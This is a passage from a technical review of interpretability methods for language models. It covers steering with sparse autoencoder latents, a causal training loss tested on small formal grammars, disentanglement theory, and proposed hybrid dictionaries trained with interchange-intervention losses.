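Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on that weakness. They left the SAEs unchanged and replaced the descriptions with labels from existing datasets, the tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A latent predicts a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it fires exceeds a threshold. They scored these predictions with an $F_1$ score adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. They dropped tags with few posts, as well as latents that had little effect on the output according to a separate measure.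 They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each of 11 forums.

On Gemma-2-9B, the latents chosen this way steered far better than the AxBench results had suggested. With the tags from several forums, they came close to LoRA's AxBench score, which Wu and colleagues had measured at about 0.6 for this model. LoRA is a finetuning method that trains small additions to the network's weights. Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia descriptions and got low scores, in line with AxBench. Leaving out the measure of output effect made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to tags.

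AxBench starts from a sample of concepts and looks for a direction for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from about 131,000 latents and report on the few that best match a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE latents steer well and that labels can be used to find them. It is still unclear whether an SAE has a good latent for a concept that the investigator needs.

They also used different layers and SAEs, and they chose the steering strength separately for each latent, using 20 instructions. They write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept, so this last difference may matter less than the reply implies.

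### Attributes that nobody listed

All the supervised dictionaries in this section start from a list of attributes, and a fully supervised dictionary cannot find an attribute that is not on the list. For IOI, the list came from a manual study of the circuit. For AxBench, it came from SAE latents, so its concepts originally came from training without labels.

If an unlisted attribute varies independently of the listed ones, it averages out of every vector and stays in the reconstruction error. The sufficiency test may then show that something is missing, but not what. If the unlisted attribute correlates with a listed one, it becomes part of that attribute's vectors. Suppose GPT-2 Small has a direction for the gender usually associated with a name. Every prompt with Mary as the indirect object shares that gender, so the direction becomes part of Mary's vector and of the vector for every other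 name of the same gender. The dictionary would still reconstruct the activations well, but it would contain no vector for gender. An SAE could learn one latent for the whole group, and Makelov and colleagues did include gender among the descriptions they tried on SAE latents. The latents also helped them find several details of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

A supervised dictionary is easy to extend once someone has thought of a concept to add. Wu and colleagues note that a new concept can be added without retraining the rest of the dictionary, and they suggest using SAEs and supervised methods together.

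## A causal loss built from pairs of tokens, tested on formal languages

A supervised dictionary needs a list of attributes before training starts. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, proposed a training term that needs no such list. It pairs tokens from the same sequence and uses the network's own outputs in place of labels. They tested it on artificial languages, where researchers know the rules that generate the text and can check each latent against them.

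### Three small languages

Each language comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols at random, starting from one symbol, until only words remain. Dyck-2 consists of all correctly matched sequences of two kinds of brackets, such as "[ ]". To generate these sequences, a model must track which brackets are still open.

Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator in front of its operands. Numbers are single digits, and operators take one, two or three operands. A counter is enough to tell when an expression is complete. It starts at 1, adds $n-1$ for each token that takes $n$ operands, and reaches 0 at the end of the expression. In "plus 3 minus 7", where "minus" takes a single operand, the counter goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and 0.

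The third language, English, has 60 words, ten for each of six parts of speech, and only simple sentences with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object. Its rules are strict. For example, the word after an adjective is always a noun.

Menon and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations on each language. More than 99% of the strings each model generated were valid. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer, using either the usual sparsity penalty or the top-K rule.

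### Latents that match the grammar without controlling the output

Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand, found clear descriptions for many of them, and measured how well each description correlated with the latent's activity. In Expr, one latent fired when exactly one more expression was needed (correlation 0.972). In English, there were latents for adjectives (0.985), adverbs (0.999), verbs, and conjunctions. In Dyck-2, one latent fired for tokens inside at least 11 open brackets (0.924).

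To test whether the transformer used these latents, they clamped one latent to a fixed value at every token, decoded the altered code and ran the second layer on the result. The values ranged from $-v_{\max}$ to $v_{\max}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the latent's largest absolute value on a sample of 1,280 sequences.

Changing the Expr latent had no effect. One unfinished expression needed four more expressions, and the model wrote four whether the latent was set to its minimum, zero or its maximum. The same happened in three other examples, which needed one, two and eight. In English, clamping the adjective latent hardly changed the mix of parts of speech, though it should have changed how often nouns appeared. Clamping latents for other parts of speech also had little effect.

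Menon and colleagues do not discuss one possible explanation for the English result. The English latents came from an SAE that allowed 128 latents to be active at once, as many as the activation has coordinates. A code this dense can store the same fact in many latents, so if one is changed, the others may still determine the output. The Expr SAE was sparser, with at most 16 of its 256 latents active, although other latents could also have stored the count there.

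The SAEs were also very sensitive to their settings. The table shows what percentage of the transformer's generated strings were valid when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. A pre-bias is a learned vector that shifts the activation before encoding.

| What is normalized | Penalty: Dyck-2 | Penalty: Expr | Penalty: English | Top-K: Dyck-2 | Top-K: Expr | Top-K: English |
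|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 33.31 | 0.29 | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
| Input and decoder, with pre-bias | 0.0 | 6.50 | 1.13 | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| Input | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.37 |

Top-K SAEs usually did better, and nearly all the latents with clear descriptions came from them. But normalizing both the input and the reconstruction ruined even these. A new loss tested at only one setting could therefore look good or bad for reasons unrelated to the loss.

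### The causal term

Menon and colleagues add a third term to the SAE loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{caus}}$$

A term that simply rewarded latents for changing the output would encourage arbitrary changes and work against separating the concepts. They wanted changes in the code to have predictable effects instead. Let $g$ stand for everything that happens after encoding: the SAE decodes the code, the second layer runs, and the network produces its logits, the scores for each possible next token. The causal term then takes these steps:

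1. Choose a token and compute its code $c_1$.
2. Among the other tokens in the same sequence, find the one whose code $c_2$ is nearest to $c_1$.
3. Draw a number $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1 and mix the codes in that proportion.
4. Run the rest of the network on the mixed code.
5. Mix the outputs for the two original codes in the same proportion, and compare.

The loss is the mean squared difference between the two results:

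$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{caus}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(g\big(\lambda c_1 + (1-\lambda)c_2\big),\;\; \lambda\, g(c_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(c_2)\Big)$$

Choosing the nearest token keeps the intervention small, so the loss term trains the dictionary on slight changes to a code rather than on overwriting it.

Suppose the code has two latents and the network has two logits, one for "noun" and one for "verb". The noun logit is 3 times the first latent. The verb logit stays at zero until the second latent passes 0.5, and from there it rises by 4 for each unit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the calculation is:

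| | Code | Noun logit | Verb logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Second token | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Target: average of the two outputs | | 4.5 | 1 |
| Output for the average code | (1.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0 |

The noun logit matches its target and the verb logit is off by 1, so the loss is $(0^2 + 1^2)/2 = 0.5$. Training can lower the loss by turning the second latent's direction until the verb logit is proportional to the latent, for instance 2 times its value. The two outputs would stay the same, and the average code would give a verb logit of 1.

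The loss would also fall to zero if the second latent pointed in a direction that has no effect on the network's output, because the verb logit would then be zero in all three runs. The term penalizes a curved response but not the absence of one. Only the reconstruction term discourages such inert latents, and it does not measure their effect on the output.

The target of the causal term is a mixture of the network's own outputs, so no one has to name a variable or assign a latent to it. An interchange loss, which a later section places inside a sparse dictionary, takes its target from a causal model instead. The causal term also mixes the whole code at once, so it does not distinguish a latent for country from one for language. When $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, the mixed code is one of the originals and the loss is zero for any dictionary, so the term gives no training signal for a complete swap,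 which is the operation an interchange loss uses.

### Results with the causal term

In English, SAEs trained with the causal term had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping them changed the generated text as the grammar predicts. Clamping adjective latents to high values produced more nouns, and clamping verb latents to high values produced fewer verbs. Clamping adverb latents favoured conjunctions and more adverbs, the only words that can follow an adverb. Clamping probably had these effects because the response is nearly linear, so a larger clamp value pushes the output further in the same direction.

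Each part of speech had several latents, up to 15 for adjectives in one example. In the fuller tests of the causal term, Menon and colleagues clamped random subsets of 2, 4 or 8 latents, or all 15, together. They had clamped one latent at a time in the tests without the causal term, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. For adjectives, they also show an effect from clamping a single latent, which is the cleaner comparison. They present the effects as plots of the generated text and give no summary score for comparison with other methods.

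Once the mix of words shifted noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. Menon and colleagues relate this to how hard it is to separate concepts that are correlated in the data, and to other studies in which interventions made a model's text less coherent. The test itself probably contributes, because it clamps the latent at every token. A successful adjective latent therefore pushes the model to produce a noun after every word, and this grammar never allows two nouns in a row. Clamping the latent at a single position would show whether the intervention damages anything else.

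Menon and colleagues report neither the value of $\beta$ nor any reconstruction figures for SAEs trained with the term, so it is unknown how much the term worsens reconstruction. It clearly reduced coverage. The conjunction latent disappeared, and they found no interpretable latents in Expr and Dyck-2, where ordinary SAEs had latents for the counter and the bracket depth.

They attribute the loss of coverage to the term's preference for linear responses. The second layer consists of attention, which draws on other tokens and is strongly nonlinear, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and is closer to linear. The MLP can determine on its own what may follow an adjective, verb or adverb in this grammar, because that depends only on the word itself. Attention is needed for nouns, because what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object.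 Counting operands and tracking open brackets also require attention.

To check this, they clamped an adjective latent to its maximum and passed the resulting change through one part of the layer at a time. They compared the predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Changing only the MLP's output gave predictions close to those of the fully clamped run (a divergence of 0.0065) and far from those of the normal run (1.29). Changing only the attention output gave almost the same predictions as the normal run. The clamp therefore affects the output through the MLP, as they predicted.

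Menon and colleagues also tested how the change reaches the MLP, which receives both the original activation and the output of attention. The explanation predicts that the change arrives directly, but the published figures suggest that it arrives through attention. Altering only attention's contribution to the MLP gave predictions close to the clamped run (0.04), while altering the direct contribution left them close to the normal run (0.0048). They describe the results as expected, so they may have swapped two labels. If the figures are correct, the adjective latent does act through attention, and the explanation for the missing latents needs revising.

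### Why pairs might help

Learning from pairs comes from research on images. A disentangled representation gives each factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position, its own coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone.

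By their theorem, any set of two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density has infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ that mix every factor into every coordinate but leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, if size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent normal variables with equal variance, the mixtures $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and have the same distribution. A generator built on the mixtures can produce exactly the same images as one built on size and brightness, so a method that uses only the images cannot identify the true pair.

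The theorem does not rule out methods that make the right assumptions about the data, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

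SAEs do assume more, since they look for sparse sums of directions, and the theorem does not rule out success under that assumption. Classical dictionary learning has proofs of recovery, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that these proofs require the dictionary's directions to be nearly uncorrelated, which may not be true of the concepts in a language model.

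A few labels can supply information that unlabelled data lack. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) compared using 100 labelled images to choose among models trained without labels with using them in a classification loss during training. Training with the labels did better in 70.5% of trials. On one dataset of toy objects, an encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images. Both findings support a hybrid objective that combines an unsupervised loss with a loss on the labels.

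The advantage shrank when the labels covered only two of the factors, the case closest to a dictionary with a few supervised latents. Training on these partial labels did better than using them for selection in 50.0% of trials with 100 examples, which is no advantage, and in 62.6% with 1,000 examples.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) shows that pairs of images can replace labels. The images in each pair share some factors and differ in others, like two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, a model that matches the distribution of such pairs must separate the factors, even if nobody knows which ones changed. The proof requires the number of changed factors to be known, the factors to be continuous and independent, and the process that turns factors into images to be smooth and reversible.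 The set of shared factors must also vary enough between pairs to single out each factor.

Their practical method encodes both images and compares them coordinate by coordinate. It treats the coordinates that differ least as shared and replaces each one's two values with their average, so the model has to use the other coordinates to encode whatever changed. Models trained this way consistently outperformed unsupervised ones, and they did better when fewer factors changed within a pair.

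The theorem about image pairs gives no guarantee for Menon and colleagues' causal term, because their pairs do not meet its conditions. Two video frames share most of their factors regardless of the encoder. The causal term takes both tokens from one sequence, but it chooses the partner by distances in the code, which is still being trained. Menon and colleagues relate their approach to "match pairing", which *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) defines as pairs that share values for a known subset of factors. The factors that two paired tokens share are unknown here, and the loss does not identify them. The evidence for the causal term is therefore the English experiment.

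### From small grammars to language models

Menon and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, but they expect latents without causal effects to be common in larger models too, citing the study of city facts in GPT-2 Small. Other evidence is more favourable to ordinary SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues could redirect Pythia's predictions by replacing latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen found latents that steer Gemma well.

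In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, covering 3.9 million latents in six language models. They looked for latents tied to a single word and its variants, an easy case because the right description is obvious. Setting these latents to zero significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, but many of the effects were small. For ordinary nouns, the largest group, only 13% of latents changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% for numbers.

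The effects also depended on who had trained the SAE. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues describe these latents as locally redundant. Single latents can therefore fail in language models as they did in the small grammars, but this is not the general rule, so a causal term needs testing against several kinds of SAE.

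Nobody appears to have run such a test of Menon and colleagues' loss yet. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduces the formula and says the causal term ensures that interventions have predictable effects, which the formula does not guarantee. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares types of SAE on a formal language with parts of speech, but for that language it reports only reconstruction error, $F_1$ scores and the number of latents that never fire, none of which involves an intervention.

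Joshi and colleagues take up the theory of pairs more directly, with a different loss. Their sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between the activations for two texts. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", for example, differ in three concepts and share two. If $\delta$ is the difference between the activations, the encoder $r$ and decoder $q$, both linear apart from a constant shift, solve

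$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta))\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta)\rVert_1 \le \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ limits how many concepts the code can change at once. They prove that the version of this problem that counts nonzero latents recovers each varying concept, up to order and scale. The proof assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, that it has at least as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, and that no two concepts always change together.

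Joshi and colleagues measured how well latents correlated with the true concepts on Gemma-2-2B. When two concepts were correlated in the data, the new method scored 0.905 and a published SAE scored 0.576. On real datasets the gap was often small. For whether a model refuses a request, the new method scored 0.623 and the published SAE 0.612, while a linear probe with access to the labels reached 0.900. They also used a latent for gender to steer the model towards female pronouns, and it took effect at lower strengths than the published SAE's latent. However, their training loss is computed only from activations, without running the network forward to measure what a latent does.

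## Putting a full interchange loss inside a sparse dictionary

Nobody appears to have trained an SAE or a transcoder (a related design that predicts a layer's output from its input) on a language model with an interchange loss. The objective below combines published parts and is therefore untested.

Some existing methods come close to training a sparse dictionary with a full interchange loss. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves latents for named concepts and amplifies one of them to change a model's answer, but only as a test after training. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), uses swaps between Tokyo and Paris to train a mask over the latents, but leaves the latents themselves fixed. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that other researchers have improved SAEs with gradients from the language model, but that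 this requires many computationally intensive backward passes.

A related method learns features from classes of behaviour, such as refusing or answering a request. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues assume that changing one feature is enough to move some inputs from one class to another, and they build this assumption into the loss. On synthetic data with known factors, they compared their method with a plain autoencoder and with one that also predicted the class. Adding the prediction loss to the autoencoder improved the match to the true factors in three of six settings and worsened it in the other three. The one-feature constraint gave the best match in all six, with average correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Whether a supervised term helps or harms may therefore depend on how it uses the labels. However, their features do not form a sparse dictionary,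 and training does not swap activations inside the network.

### The objective and its gradients

Let the encoder be $c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + a)$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $E$, and let $f_i$ be the dictionary directions, each of length one. The set $S$ contains the latents reserved for the variable in question. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the swap and the hybrid objective from the opening section are then

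$$x' = x_b + \sum_{j \in S}\big(c_j(x_s) - c_j(x_b)\big) f_j$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_b - \hat{x}_b \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c(x_b) \rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{x \leftarrow x'}(b),\; y^{*}\big)$$

The cross-entropy term is the one Mueller and colleagues use to train DAS. The other two terms don't require pairs, so they also work on general text, which gives the free latents more to learn from than the task prompts alone.

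The difference form keeps the reconstruction error, while swapping inside the code and decoding the result would lose it. Huang and colleagues point out that an SAE's translation into latents is reversible only when the reconstruction error is zero. With a decoded swap, the network might answer wrongly because the reconstruction lost information unrelated to the variable, which would raise the swap loss even if the supervised latents were right. With the difference form, a source with the same supervised latents as the base leaves the activation unchanged.

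Keeping the error has a disadvantage too. If the dictionary misses part of the country component, that part still describes the base city after the swap. The network may then give the old answer, which raises the loss and trains the supervised latents to cover the missing part.

The three terms act on different parameters. Let $g$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $x'$, which backpropagation carries down through the frozen later layers. For a supervised latent $j$, the swap term contributes

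$$\nabla_{f_j} = \beta\,\big(c_j(x_s) - c_j(x_b)\big)\, g$$

$$\nabla_{w_j} = \beta\,(g \cdot f_j)\big(\mathbf{1}[c_j(x_s) > 0]\,x_s - \mathbf{1}[c_j(x_b) > 0]\,x_b\big)$$

| Term | Encoder rows it changes | Directions it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | All active latents | All active latents |
| Sparsity | All active latents | None |
| Swap | Supervised latents active on the base or the source | Supervised latents with different values on the two |

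Free latents do not appear in the formula for $x'$, so the swap term affects them only indirectly, by changing what the supervised latents leave for them to reconstruct.

Both the encoder and the directions need training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a direction can point at the right feature even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. The swap term cannot repair a latent that is zero on both inputs, because the gradients for its encoder and its direction are then both zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two remedies from ordinary SAE training. One initializes the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary, and the other adds a loss that trains inactive latents on the reconstruction error. It should also help to initialize each supervised latent from an average over labelled activations, like the vectors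 in Makelov and colleagues' dictionary.

A hard top-K rule makes the problem worse. Suppose $K = 2$ and, before selection, two free latents have values of 3.0 and 2.0 on Paris while the country latent has 1.9. The rule sets the country latent to zero. Raising its value by slightly more than 0.1 would switch it on at about 2.0, but the gradient does not include this jump because it is computed with the selected set held fixed. The swap term cannot lower the free latents either. A simple solution is to apply the top-K rule only to the free latents.

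### A toy example with two correlated attributes

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a city is in France, the second is 1 if people there speak French, and each is 0 otherwise. Paris is (1, 1), Geneva is (0, 1) and Tokyo is (0, 0). The later layers use a separate coordinate for each question. The log-odds of answering "yes" are $8(x_1 - 0.5)$ when the question is whether the city is in France, and $8(x_2 - 0.5)$ when it is whether people there speak French.

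An SAE with two latents could learn either of these dictionaries:

| | Merged | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Second direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Code for Paris | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Code for Geneva | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Code for Tokyo | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average sum of latents | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Tokyo after receiving Paris's second latent | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
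| Tokyo after receiving Paris's first latent | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every city exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower for the merged dictionary, which needs only one latent for Paris. No other dictionary can do better on these cities, because the latents for an exactly reconstructed activation always sum to at least the activation's length. Training with the ordinary SAE loss therefore merges country and language, even though the network uses them separately.

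We reserve the first latent for country and the second for language, and add a swap term for each. When Tokyo's language latent is replaced with Paris's, the network should predict that people in Tokyo speak French. In the merged dictionary, the language latent is zero for both cities, so the swap changes nothing and the cross-entropy is 4.02, compared with 0.02 in the separate dictionary. Separating the attributes raises the sparsity penalty on Paris by $0.59\alpha$. With one such swap for every Paris activation, the separate dictionary therefore has the lower loss if $\beta$ is more than about $0.15\alpha$.

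The reconstruction term helps separate country from language. Once the language latent accounts for (0, 1) in Paris's activation, only (1, 0) remains, so the country latent must point in that direction for the reconstruction to be exact. DAS has no reconstruction term, so it lacks this constraint.

In practice the separation may be incomplete. If $\alpha = \beta$ and reconstruction stays exact, the loss is lowest when Paris's language latent is about 0.78 and the country latent still carries the other 0.22. At that point the cross-entropy has fallen to 0.10, and lowering it further would increase the sparsity penalty by more than it reduced the cross-entropy.

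### Why other attributes need their own term

The toy example worked because language had its own latent and its own swaps. Suppose the investigator supervises only country. When Tokyo receives Paris's country latent, the merged dictionary gives (1, 1) and the separate one gives (1, 0). Both make the network answer that the city is in France, with a cross-entropy of 0.02. The swap term no longer distinguishes them, so the sparsity penalty again selects the merged dictionary.

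The remedy is the isolation requirement from Huang and colleagues' multi-task version of DAS. If $b'$ is a prompt about a different attribute, $x'$ is now its activation after the swap, and $y_{b'}$ is its answer before the swap, the extra term is

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{x \leftarrow x'}(b'),\; y_{b'}\big)$$

On the question of whether people in Tokyo speak French, the cross-entropy is 4.02 with the merged dictionary and 0.02 with the separate one. The loss term protects only the attributes that the training prompts cover, so an investigator who never asks about language will not notice that the country latent changes the language.

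*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) offers a way to limit side effects without listing attributes. It proves that if the dictionary's directions are almost perpendicular, changing one latent causes only limited distortion in the model's output. In the toy example, however, two perpendicular directions can both mix country with language. The pair (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) does this while being exactly perpendicular and reconstructing all three cities, and its average latent sum is 0.94, compared with 1.00 for the separate dictionary.

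### Evidence from subspace methods

No experiment has tested this objective, but work on subspaces shows how much its supervised term might contribute and which of its inputs matter. Interchange training normally needs an executable causal model and a list of base and source pairs with the correct answer for each. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI; Muratore and Mathis, 2026) trains a subspace on swaps, as DAS does, but the investigator writes only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

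One of their tasks is multiple choice, and the variable is the position of the correct option. A base question about the colour of coconuts labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer the coconut question with A, its fourth label. Each prompt's answer list is its own labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes the source's position.

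The frozen model supplies the targets. If $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer on the list, its share of the probability on prompt $x$ is

$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_{k} p(o_k \mid x)}$$

Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. Dividing each by their total, 0.85, gives a share of 0.82 for C and 0.06 for each of the others. Training minimises a divergence between the source's shares and the base's shares after the swap. The target therefore includes the model's uncertainty and mistakes, and neither base nor source needs a correct answer.

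To see which part of the usual supervision matters, Muratore and Mathis varied the pairing and the targets separately at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling which of the benchmark's source prompts went with which base prompt hardly changed interchange intervention accuracy when the model supplied the targets (89.94% against 89.87%). When the causal model supplied them, shuffling lowered accuracy from 91.40% to 90.06%. The choice of sources mattered more. Drawing them from the 108 base prompts instead of the benchmark's separate source prompts lowered accuracy to 84.24%. Random pairs from all 383 usable prompts raised it to 90.84%, close to the fully supervised result.

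PSI also scored higher than the published DAS results on several tasks, but it had trained on more data and for longer. With the same number of updates and training examples, the two methods did about equally well on this task. PSI reached 89.0% to 92.0%, depending on how the loss treated probability outside the answer list, and DAS reached 91.7%. These results suggest that a large, varied set of source prompts would help a hybrid dictionary more than careful pairing.

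The model's own answers can even be a better training target than correct answers when the aim is to describe the model. Gemma-2-2B answered 79.7% of the natural science training questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis tested swaps on 111 held-out pairs in which the model got the source question wrong. After the swap, the output for the base input matched the model's actual answer to the source question in 85.9% of these pairs if training had used the model's probabilities, and in 72.1% if it had used correct answers. Training on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark, which rewards correct answers (71.45% against 70.03%).

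PSI did worse on RAVEL, the benchmark of city attributes, where it trailed DAS in all six combinations of two models and three attributes, by 1 to 7 percentage points at the best layer. RAVEL requires isolation, so PSI uses the source's shares if the prompt asks about the swapped attribute and the base's own shares otherwise. Muratore and Mathis attribute the shortfall to the targets. Their answer list combines countries, continents and languages, and the model spreads its probability widely over it. For continent, the model's top entry was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. A hybrid dictionary for city facts would probably do better with answers from a causal model as targets.

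The answer list doesn't always save work either. For the carry in $47 + 28$, the list contains 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so writing it requires solving the problem.

Muratore and Mathis also ran an experiment relevant to steering, where the investigator sets a latent directly and has no source prompt to copy from. They trained a small controller that turns a requested answer into a change within the subspace. When they trained the controller and subspace together, the model gave the requested option 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the same controller in a subspace that DAS had already learned. Over three random seeds, joint training lowered interchange accuracy by 1.9 points and raised control success by 7.9. Swap training alone may therefore leave a latent harder to set by hand than it could be.

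### Swaps along a path the network does not normally use

Swapping a subspace can produce the right answer without changing anything the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023, in work separate from their supervised dictionaries, how DAS can find such a subspace. The subspace combines a direction that varies with the input but has no effect on the output and a dormant direction, which affects the output but does not vary across natural inputs.

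Suppose an activation has a coordinate $u$ that is 1 for cities in France and 0 for others, but that later layers ignore. A second coordinate $d$ is 0 for every natural input, although the network would answer "France" if it exceeded 0.4. Replacing Tokyo's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) with Paris's changes Tokyo's $(u, d)$ from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The network then answers "France", so the swap counts as a success, even though the network normally finds the country without using $u$ or $d$.

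A hybrid objective gives some protection that DAS lacks. A latent with this direction can reconstruct Paris's (1, 0) only as (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5. But a free latent with the direction (0.71, −0.71) can cancel the unwanted half and remove the error, with an extra sparsity penalty of only $0.41\alpha$. The misleading direction may therefore remain if $\beta$ is large, so it would be sensible to check whether the supervised directions include components that hardly vary on natural inputs.

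Even if a direction lies on a path the model naturally uses, the model may use others too. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with letter labels, then swapped the values in those subspaces from letter questions into questions with digit labels. The model's answer moved to the source's position in only 45 to 49% of pairs, although the model answers 95% of digit questions correctly. They conclude that the model does not rely on the subspace alone for digit questions. In slides for *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found a pathway that does something and claiming to have found the only one. A successful swap supports the first claim better than the second.

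### Flexible maps can fit almost any causal model

DAS looks for variables with a linear map. A more flexible map could find variables that the network stores non-linearly, but it may also fit a causal model that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear map can align any causal model with a network. Intuitively, if an activation still contains enough information to identify the input, the map can itself compute the variable and write back an activation that produces the required answer.

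Muratore and Mathis keep their map linear for this reason, but *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trains a small non-linear network to edit activations until the model's next-token probabilities match those for an altered prompt. Such an edit may reproduce behaviour well, but its success is weaker evidence that the model stores a particular variable in those activations.

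A sparse dictionary lies between these cases. Its edits are sums of fixed directions, but the ReLU encoder makes their sizes a non-linear function of the activation. With enough supervised latents, it could act as a lookup table, with one latent per training city whose direction forces the right answer. Using few latents per variable makes this harder, and testing on cities outside the training set would reveal it. The DAS experiment with random networks suggests also trying the same objective on an untrained network. If it succeeds there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what that network learned.

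### Activations outside the natural distribution

Swapping part of an activation can produce a combination that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $1.41r$ from the centre. Some single-coordinate swaps have this effect for natural distributions of almost any shape, with the exception of a box aligned with the coordinates.

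They also measured the problem in practice by comparing natural activations with the results of three interventions: adding the average difference between two groups, substituting SAE reconstructions, and swapping with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than variation within natural data would explain. The difference form avoids the shift caused by inserting an SAE reconstruction, but the swap itself can still cause one.

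Grant and colleagues consider such shifts harmless for most claims if the change does not affect later layers or if the activation stays within the region where the network gives the intended answer. The shifts become a problem when they activate a hidden pathway, as in the example of $u$ and $d$, or alter behaviour that the test does not cover.

Some shifts are also unavoidable when attributes are correlated. In the toy example, replacing Tokyo's country with Paris's but keeping Tokyo's language produces (1, 0), which represents a city in France where people do not speak French. None of the three cities has this activation, but the test for isolation depends on it.

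Grant and colleagues propose the counterfactual latent (CL) loss to keep swaps closer to natural activations. DAS uses the causal model to predict the answer after a swap, while the CL loss uses it to predict which natural activation should result and trains the swapped activation towards that. In a language model that judges prices, adding the loss to Boundless DAS reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering accuracy on the task. A version restricted to the directions that carry the causal variables also improved swaps on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues call the method an initial step because it reduces harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

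A hybrid objective could add this loss, but only for combinations that occur in the data. If Paris receives Tokyo's country and keeps its language, the result should be (0, 1), and Geneva provides a natural activation to train towards. No city in the data combines Paris's country with Tokyo's language, so the CL loss has no target for that swap.

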